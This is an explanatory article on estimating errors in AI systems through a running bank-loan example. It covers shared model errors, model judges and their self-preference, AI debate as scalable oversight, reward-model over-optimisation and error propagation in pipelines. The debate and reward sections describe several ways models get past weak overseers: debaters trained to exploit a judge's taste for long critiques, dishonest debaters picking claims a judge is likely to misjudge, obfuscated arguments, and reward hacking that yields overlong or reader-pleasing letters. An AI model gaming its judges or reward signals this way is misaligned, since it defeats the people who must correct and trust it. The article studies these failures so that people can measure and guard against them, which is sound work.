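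Kim and colleagues tested the theory with 60 applicants and 30 employers that had one job each. When every employer used the same model, applicants who found a job got one they preferred more, on average, than when employers used different models or chose at random. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to all 30 employers was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model.

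Employers did worse when they all used the same model, which gave the applicants whom people had rated highest the lowest chance of being hired. They did best when they used the latest models from five companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but they were also more accurate, which mattered more here than diversity.

The benefit to applicants is an average over those who find a job. It excludes half the applicants in this simulation, because that many had to go without a job whatever the employers did. Sharing a model affects which people are left out, and if employers keep using the same model, it may reject the same people every time they apply. Two regulators could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from this simulation if one cares about the typical hired worker and the other about people who can never get hired.

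An employer can't measure systemic exclusion by auditing its own model, because it doesn't know whom the other employers rejected. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that few studies have looked at correlations across models or at several firms sharing a model. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run standard audits to measure how similar employers' biases are. If such an audit gave every employer's system the same applications, the regulator could also count the applicants whom every system rejects.

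## Model judges and debates: estimating the error of an assessed result

Some systems have a judge check another component's output. The bank could have one model propose a decision on each loan and a second model accept or reject the proposal. Developers also use judges to score other models, because checking thousands of answers by hand takes too long. If they know only that a judge is right on 80% of questions, the bank can't tell how many accepted proposals are wrong, and developers can't tell how far off the scores are.

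Suppose the questions have four options, and a judge that is right on 80% of them grades a model that is right on 60%. The judge accepts an answer if it matches its own, which happens when both are right or when both make the same mistake:

reported accuracy = share both right + share both wrong × share of those joint errors that match.

| How the errors fall | Both right | Same wrong answer | Reported accuracy | Accepted answers that are wrong |
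|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent, and wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options | 48% | 2.7% | 51% | 5% |
| The judge knows everything the model knows, and 60% of their joint errors match | 60% | 12% | 72% | 17% |

The true accuracy is 60% in both rows. The judge's estimate is 9 points too low in the first row and 12 points too high in the second. A bank that acts only on answers the judge accepts would make mistakes three times as often with the second judge, even though that judge never rejects a correct answer.

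To correct the score, a tester needs the judge's false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and its false rejection rate (the share of right answers it rejects). Then

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate).

In the second row, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, so the formula gives (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.60. In the first row, the two rates are 6.7% and 20%. Both rates depend on which model the judge is grading, so Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pair of judge and model against known answers. The need for known answers limits how much work a judge can save. Kohli reports that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of known answers needed by more than half.

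Judges that read a whole solution can also differ in strictness. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions for shortcuts that avoid the analysis a science problem is meant to test. Gemini flagged 26.4% of the solutions and Claude 25.8%, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. The judges missed shortcuts on problems too hard for them, so a low count may partly reflect the judge's limited ability.

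### Judges that favour models like themselves

Kim and colleagues tested answer matching on the leaderboard of 71 models. They used each company's most accurate model as a judge and compared the accuracy it reported for other models with their true accuracy. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves and underrated those that were more accurate. Some also greatly overrated models from their own company.

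These errors can reverse a ranking. A copy of the judge in the example above is right on only 80% of questions but would score 100%, because it always gives the judge's answer. A better model that is right on 90% of questions, including all those the judge gets right, would score only 86% if it gave the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists it among the known faults of model judges, along with favouring longer answers and answers in a particular position. Kim and colleagues connect their results to 2024 studies of self-preference by Panickssery and colleagues and by Wataoka and colleagues. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, shared mistakes were enough to produce the favouritism. The judge's writing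 style could play no part, because the judge only supplied an answer for comparison.

When answers are longer, style and shared mistakes could both lead a judge to accept more wrong answers from its own model family than from others. A tester can measure this gap, then have a third model reword all the answers and measure it again. If the gap disappears, the judge was probably responding to style. If it remains, shared mistakes are the more likely cause.

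Developers often choose a judge from a different company to avoid self-preference, but, as with votes, this gives little protection against shared mistakes. Among Kohli's nine models, the error correlation averaged only 0.05 higher for same-family pairs than for other pairs. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models instead had to pick the better of two responses, this gap between same-family and other pairs was larger, at 0.11.

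### How many opinions a panel contains

A panel of judges decides by vote, so shared errors limit its accuracy in the same way. On the task of picking the better response, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, and its best member was right 95.5% of the time. On the original task of comparing two sentences, asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

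A unanimous panel can still be wrong fairly often. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts differed from the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimates that the rate would be about 0.02% if the judges were independent. Ambiguous sentences explain some of the difference, but even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

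*SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten three-judge panels from its five best small models. The panels' accuracy ranged from 88.8% to 89.6%, and the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases that a cheaper type of judge had got wrong with high confidence. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Agreement that strong may mean that some of the reference answers are wrong. But if the reference answers are right, a bank that sent these cases to the three models for a second opinion would have caught only one error.

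Panels may do better when their members know different things. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents in a failed multi-agent system to identify which part had caused the failure. Each agent first reviewed the session from its own role and then voted privately. These votes identified the cause more accurately than a single outside judge in all nine combinations of model and test set. When the agents read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to agree on the same cause, and it was often the wrong one.

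### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge that knows less than the model that wrote an answer may be unable to assess it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a remedy in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. If one debater tells the bank's judge that an applicant's income has been steady for five years, the other can point to the one bank statement that contradicts this, so the judge has to check only that statement instead of all five years of them.

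The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a mathematical argument for it. If both sides play perfectly, a judge that can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on the small questions it has to decide.

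Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could show the judge quotes that software had verified, and the judge decided when to end the debate. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges did better with debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

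Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

Part of that gain comes from learning what was in the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone, on tasks including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate usually beat consultancy, but that is a low bar because the adviser in consultancy tries to mislead the judge in half the cases. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat the judge's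 own answer.

### Does a judge's own accuracy predict its accuracy after a debate?

Debate can make one judge more accurate and another less accurate, even when the two start out about equally accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. Before the debates, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 85.3%. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 78.9%, so Claude Sonnet 4's error rate was more than twice GPT-5.2's. Each of these two changes is close to the threshold of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell much further, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is slightly worse than guessing between the two answers.

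Elasky and colleagues looked for what does predict the effect. In their version, one model proposes a solution and defends it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. They compared the judge's verdicts with and without the critic, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change from adding a critic (points) | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution itself |
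|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 91% |

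The two judges that could solve the fewest problems gained about as much from debate as any other judge. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The gpt-oss judge checked the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 31% with one. It seems to have relied on the critic's opinion, which was no better than its own.

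The data can't show which condition matters more, because there were only five combinations and both conditions failed in the same two. The combinations that gained were also the most capable. Still, a developer can test both conditions with little effort before building a debate system. A single critique may be enough, since further rounds of argument hardly changed the verdicts.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human judges gained more from debate than most of the models did. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of the rise could come from people swapping one guess for another. Among people who had seen a debate, verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, compared with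 61.3% for all verdicts. Only 28% of verdicts met that threshold, so a system that relied on them would need another way to decide the rest.

To estimate a debate system's error, the bank has to run debates on past applications with known outcomes and count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, as with a vote. In the three combinations where debate helped, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions but rejected right ones about as often as before.

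### When debaters choose what the judge sees

Even an error rate measured on real debates is an average, and a debater who wants to win has no reason to make average arguments. Suppose a judge misjudges 1% of claims, and a dishonest debater can choose among 100 claims that would each win the case if the judge believed it. If the judge's errors on these claims are independent, the chance that it misjudges at least one is

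1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

If a debater has 10 claims to choose from, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one is about 10%, and with 500 claims it is over 99%. If the judge's errors cluster on a few topics, the chance would be higher for cases about those topics and lower for most others. The debater also has to find a claim the judge gets wrong, and the opponent may persuade the judge to correct the mistake. But the 1% figure alone gives the bank no assurance against a skilled debater.

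Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far presentation can sway human judges. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side argued manipulatively, for example with extra length, needless jargon or faulty logic. This moved the 369 participants' verdicts towards the manipulative side by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 14.

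Each style appeared equally often on the true and the false side, so its effects on average accuracy would roughly cancel. But a debater defending a falsehood would get the style's whole benefit if its honest opponent argued plainly. The effect of untested rhetoric may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge.

They also report that participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could be due to two of the mysteries being harder rather than to speaking order.

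Training can teach debaters to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions before a weaker judge. When critiques could be any length, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every case, because the judge favoured long critiques. When critiques were limited to 150 words or fewer, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than when it saw solutions without any critique. How much the judge's accuracy fell during training therefore depended on the length limit.

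*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters put to them. A person who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the questions in a debate if the debaters mostly choose questions from that 1%. Testers can see which questions the debaters choose, so they can take a sample from real debates, have experts answer it with more time, and compare the experts' answers with the judge's.

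The post also proposes a rule to protect against judge errors in unknown places. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose up to, say, 1% of questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

One commenter on the post asked how anyone could establish that the judge's error rate is below 1% when nobody knows the right answers. A reply suggested comparing the judge with larger teams of experts who have more time, or raising the limit until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little. Another objection in the comments was that any single case depends on a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If the limit is 1% of all the questions the bank might ask about its applicants, Bob could replace every answer about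 one applicant, and Alice could never win that case. The rule therefore needs a limit based on the questions relevant to the case, which are much harder to define in advance.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win without exploiting any mistake by the judge. Suppose it supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. This is called an obfuscated argument, and an honest opponent who has to name the faulty step has one chance in 100 of picking it. A judge that accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw will accept this one. Rejecting all long arguments would prevent that, but the judge would then reject sound ones too.

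Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then says whether an estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues with a smaller claim until the judge can check one directly. In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%, and a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

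The protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided that its argument is stable. An argument is stable if slightly different probabilities for its smaller claims wouldn't change the conclusion. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is not stable. If each step has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole chain has only a 37% chance. An honest prover with a sound chain like this could lose, because it would have to prove that estimates of 99% are too low. It would need a different argument, with fewer essential steps or several separate reasons for the same conclusion.

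*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that allows less stable arguments but catches wrong answers less often as a result. The paper measures an argument's sensitivity, roughly the number of separate groups of smaller claims that could each overturn the conclusion. The protocol catches a wrong answer with probability 1/sensitivityᵈ, where d is the number of levels into which the debaters break the argument down. With a sensitivity of 3 and four levels, it catches a wrong answer once in 81 debates on average. Developers would need to run many more debates to catch such errors reliably.

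Neither protocol removes systematic error in the judge, who still decides the small claims at the end. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), which shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and proposes diverse juries as a possible defence. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, voting panels of three or seven copies of one model were no more accurate after a debate than before it, as expected if the copies share their errors. The tests included no panels of different models, so they don't show whether such panels would do better.

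*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the related concern that, when AI is used for safety research, optimisation would concentrate its mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A version published as a post under the same title adds that debate has no good way of combining correlated evidence. For example, if three arguments for a loan all depend on the same payslip, a forged payslip undermines all three, so a judge who treats them as separate evidence will be too confident.

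## Raters and reward models: allowing for training that exploits small errors

When developers use a judge's scores to train a model, errors in those scores affect the model's answers as well as their grades. Suppose the bank wants a model to write letters explaining why it refused a loan. Human raters read pairs of letters and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices so that it can score any letter. They then use reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the letter-writing model to make high-scoring letters more likely. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, generates n letters for each case and sends the one with the highest score, without changing the letter-writing model.

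Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual formula that links scores to raters' choices:

probability that raters prefer the first letter = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score)).

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of half a point to 62%. So if raters choose the longer of two equally good letters 62% of the time, the reward model learns to add half a point for the extra length. Raters' random errors mostly average out over many comparisons, but a preference they share stays in the scores.

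Developers usually measure a reward model's error rate on pairs of ordinary answers. Optimisation then favours the answers with the highest scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so overrated answers become more common after optimisation.

### Picking the best of 64 letters

Suppose the reward is a letter's true quality plus 0.5 times its length. Quality and length are unrelated, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between quality and reward is 1/√1.25, or 0.894, and the reward model ranks

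1/2 + arcsin(0.894)/π = 85%

of random pairs correctly.

If the bank generates 64 letters and picks the one with the highest reward, its reward will average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.62 points. Each point of reward adds, on average, 0.8 points of quality and 0.4 of length, so the chosen letter is expected to be 2.10 standard deviations better than average and 1.05 longer. The gain in quality is close to the 2.34 that a perfect reward model would achieve, but a typical chosen letter is longer than about 85% of the original ones. If the extra trait were agreement with the reader instead of length, the bank would send letters that too readily accept an applicant's mistaken complaint.

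The reward model is also less accurate on the letters that now matter. Given the two highest-scoring letters of the 64, it ranks the better one first only about 68% of the time, because their rewards are close and much of the difference comes from length.

### When quality stops rising

In this example, quality keeps rising no matter how many letters the bank generates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for any reward that is the sum of quality and an independent error, if both follow a bell curve. Quality then accounts for a fixed share of every gain in reward, equal to the variance of quality divided by the variance of the reward. Here that share is 1/1.25, or 80%.

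Rare but very large errors have a different effect. Suppose one letter in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 100 points to its score, whatever the letter's quality. This lowers the reward model's accuracy on random pairs by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

| Letters to choose from | Gain in quality | Gain in length | Gain in quality if the phrase exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.64 | 1.26 |
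| 64 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.45 | 1.22 |

With 1,000 letters, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase and wins regardless of its quality. The 2026 paper *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* defines over-optimisation as the stage where further increases in the reward lower the true reward. It treats this as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

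Developers usually try to prevent over-optimisation with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. For a penalty of strength λ, the best possible training makes

new probability of an answer proportional to old probability × e^(reward/λ).

If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, training makes that answer about 7 times too common relative to correctly scored answers when λ is 0.5, and about 22,000 times too common when λ is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss from a faulty reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/λ.

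Whether the penalty is enough depends on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are vanishingly rare, weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

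Quality can also fall without rare, extreme errors. In the letter example, a λ of 0.5 raises quality by 2 standard deviations and length by 1, about as much as picking the best of 64. A λ of 0.1 would raise them by 10 and 5 standard deviations. Raters have never compared letters that long, so nobody knows whether the score still tracks quality at that length. Gao and colleagues say this is probably the main reason for the declines they measured. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit.

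Their experiment used a large reward model in place of human raters as the standard of true quality, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As optimisation went on, true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed

true reward = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted well. A developer who measures true quality at mild levels of optimisation may therefore be able to predict where it will peak. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline.

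Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem. Some methods train a language model directly on raters' choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of rise and fall with these methods.

### Does a better benchmark score mean a better trained model?

In best-of-n sampling, a reward model's benchmark accuracy can predict results well. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark, then used each to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result on those tests was 0.87.

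The same benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the language model being trained, even if it had a top score.

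Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had found a similar but smaller difference in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They made ten reward models by randomly flipping different shares of the training labels, and used each in turn as the true standard for the others. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Random flips make reward models noisier without biasing them towards any particular trait, so this set-up probably makes accuracy look more predictive than it would be with real raters.

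Part of the difference arises because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses their size. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training extremely slow, if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the language model usually writes. They tested six reward models, including one built to be perfectly accurate with closely spaced scores. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the spread of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. A measure that averaged spread and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, since one of the six was designed to produce it. Accuracy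 also matters more in longer training, when an inaccurate reward model can start to make the language model worse.

The effect of an error also depends on which answer is scored wrongly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which an answer gains probability faster if it is already common and its score is well above the current average. A wrong score therefore does little harm if the answer is very rare or the score stays below the average. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because the model might otherwise settle on it and take a very long time to find a better one. In one experiment, a model had to follow two instructions at once. It sometimes learned only the easier one when following just one earned half the reward, but it learned both when it was rewarded only for following both.

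Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build an accuracy measure that ignores some harmless errors, and compared it with ordinary accuracy for 13 reward models and four language models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a single low correlation would be weak evidence. But the correlations were low for all four language models, and results were similar with other data and another standard of true quality, so a strong general relation is unlikely.

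Other recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its rankings correlated at 0.26 with results from best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with those from reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. All of these values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which is too few to show that the correlations differ. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and results after training, but only among top reward models, whose scores cover a narrow range.

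*R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily when each trained the same language model, but one of the resulting models collapsed on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions. A developer could not have predicted the collapse from the benchmark scores and rising rewards alone. Benchmarks can therefore help to rule out poor reward models, but choosing among good ones requires a trial with the language model that the developer intends to train.

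### What happens to raters' preferences

Raters' small preferences can become much larger in the trained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise online posts. The summaries that raters preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but training made the model's summaries about twice as long. Raters also slightly preferred summaries that copied more from the post, and training greatly increased this preference.

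Training can produce a habit that raters showed no sign of preferring. In data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, about half of the model's answers were lists. An audit of the raters' choices would have found no bias towards lists, so measuring the raters alone can miss a bias that appears later in training.

A preference for length does not always grow during training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one language model with reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, rewards tended to rise because the answers got longer. With a 72-billion-parameter one, length stayed much more stable and the trained model scored higher on a test that adjusts for style. When language models were trained directly on raters' choices, smaller ones also relied more on length. Correcting for length in this kind of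 training changed the balance between quality and distance from the original model, but it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

The effect of training also depends on what the reward is for. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for agreeing with the source, the summaries became shorter and left out more numbers. A summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so it can score well on accuracy while giving the reader less information.

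### Why several reward models can share one weakness

Developers can combine several reward models so that no single one's mistakes decide the result. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They used a larger reward model as the true standard and compared three rules for combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters.

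In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation both with and without wrong labels. The plain average still over-optimised when labels were wrong, because one member's very high score can pull it up. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty, but a penalty of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

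Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with real raters' choices. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, using five separately pre-trained base models (pre-training is the initial training on a large body of text). The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but more than half the time, two with different base models disagreed about which of 16 answers was best. Averaging five reward models with different base models produced summaries that beat the original model's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for five that shared a base model and 85.3% for a typical single reward model.

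Yet training against the combined reward models still produced the lists and the overlong summaries, because every model scored these features highly. Taking the lowest of five scores doesn't help if all five include the same bonus for length, and neither does penalising disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves answers so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that errors shared by all the reward models remain however many are combined. If the errors instead average out to zero, training with enough reward models approaches the result of a perfect reward.

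Averaging reward models can even strengthen the effect of a shared bias. Suppose each of the bank's five models adds half a point for length, as before, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Using one model to pick the best of 64 letters raises quality by 1.56 standard deviations and length by 0.78. Using the average of all five raises quality by 1.95 and length by 0.97. Averaging cancels most of the independent error, so both quality and length have more influence on which letter is picked.

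### Testing the reward model on optimised answers

The bank therefore needs to measure the reward model's errors on answers that the optimised model writes. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on other models' answers correctly ranked 76% of pairs of answers from other models, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it was about to train. They also found that reward models with this pattern were poor at training language models and tended to cause over-optimisation.

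Wen and colleagues found that testing a reward model on answers from the language model it would train did not consistently improve predictions. But they collected those answers before training, when the language model had not yet moved towards whatever the reward model overrates. Their other results suggest that the quality of the test answers matters more than their source. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning when the test paired very good answers with middling ones. Such pairs are closer to the comparisons a reward model makes late in training. Testing more than two answers per prompt also improved predictions.

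Best-of-n sampling is an easy way to preview the effects of training before doing any. The bank can generate 64 letters for each of several hundred past refusals, select the one the reward model scores highest, and have people compare it with a randomly chosen letter for the same case. It can also measure how much the selected letters differ from the random ones in length, use of lists, agreement with the reader and other suspect traits. In the example, this would reveal the shift in length of about one standard deviation. It would probably miss faults in the kinds of letters that the original model almost never writes but that reinforcement learning may make common.

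During training, the bank should repeat the comparison at several stages and plot the rated quality against the reward. If the reward keeps rising after quality has levelled off, the model is exploiting errors. Another reward model trained on the same raters' choices is a poor substitute for people in this test. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such an evaluator missed some of the decline in quality that a separately trained language model detected.

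If the human raters who check the letters also prefer long ones, their ratings will confirm the reward model's mistake. The bank could instead ask applicants who have read their letters why they were refused and what would change the decision, and count how many answer correctly.

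## Pipelines: following an error from stage to stage

The bank could build a pipeline in which one model summarises an applicant's documents and a second model decides on the loan from that summary. Suppose the first model reports a monthly income of €3,000 as €2,700. The second model may pass the error on by assessing the applicant on the lower income. It may absorb the error, either because it checks the figure against the payslips or because the applicant would qualify on either income. Or it may enlarge the error, for instance by treating the mismatch with the application form as a sign of fraud.

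The pipeline's error rate depends on how the second model handles wrong summaries:

pipeline's error rate = share of wrong summaries × error rate after a wrong summary + share of right summaries × error rate after a right summary.

Suppose 10% of summaries contain a mistake, and the second model decides wrongly on 60% of the files with those summaries and 5% of the rest. The pipeline is then wrong on 6% + 4.5% = 10.5% of files. A tester who gave the second model only correct summaries would expect an error rate of 5%, and one who multiplied the two success rates (90% and 95%) would expect 14.5%. Ordinary tests don't measure the 60% error rate, but a tester can find it by running the second model twice on the same files, once with the actual summaries and once with corrected ones.

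Waiting for such mistakes to show up in use is less reliable. Vinay (2025) points out in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that language models state invented facts fluently, so later components process them without raising an error.

Improving an early stage can make the whole pipeline worse, even after developers retrain the later models on the improved output, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail*. The new version may be better by its own measure but lose information that a later stage needs. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may stop distinguishing between breeds, which harms a breed classifier that relies on it. In other cases, the later model is too simple or has too little training data to use the better input. Two early models can also become too similar. If a new payslip reader gives the same information as the bank's model for account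 statements, the decision model loses a second source. Wu, Guo and colleagues found such setbacks in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

### When success rates multiply

If success rates multiply, a task with 100 essential steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only about 37% of the time, like the 100-step chain in the section on debate. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they produce many pages that hold together. By the same calculation, small error rates should make such long texts almost certain to go wrong, a well-known argument that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces to the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

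Multiplying the steps' success rates always gives the chain's success rate if each rate is measured on chains in which every earlier step succeeded. If each step is tested alone, multiplying is correct only when failures are independent. Otherwise, a chain of 100 steps that each work 99% of the time can work anywhere from 99% of the time, if the same 1% of tasks fail at every step, to never, if each task fails at exactly one step. If half the tasks never fail and the other half have an independent 2% chance of failing at each step, the chain works about 57% of the time.

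Arbuzov and colleagues argue that errors matter mainly at a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections. They cite an estimate that only about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. Unequal error rates don't by themselves make a chain more reliable. A chain with ten steps that each fail 10% of the time and 90 that never fail has the same 1% average error rate as before, and it works only 35% of the time. The argument holds only if the number of key steps grows more slowly than the chain. If a chain ten times as long has only twice as many key steps, it still works 12% of the time, but with ten times as many it would almost never work. Arbuzov and colleagues present this slower growth as a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on a single benchmark.

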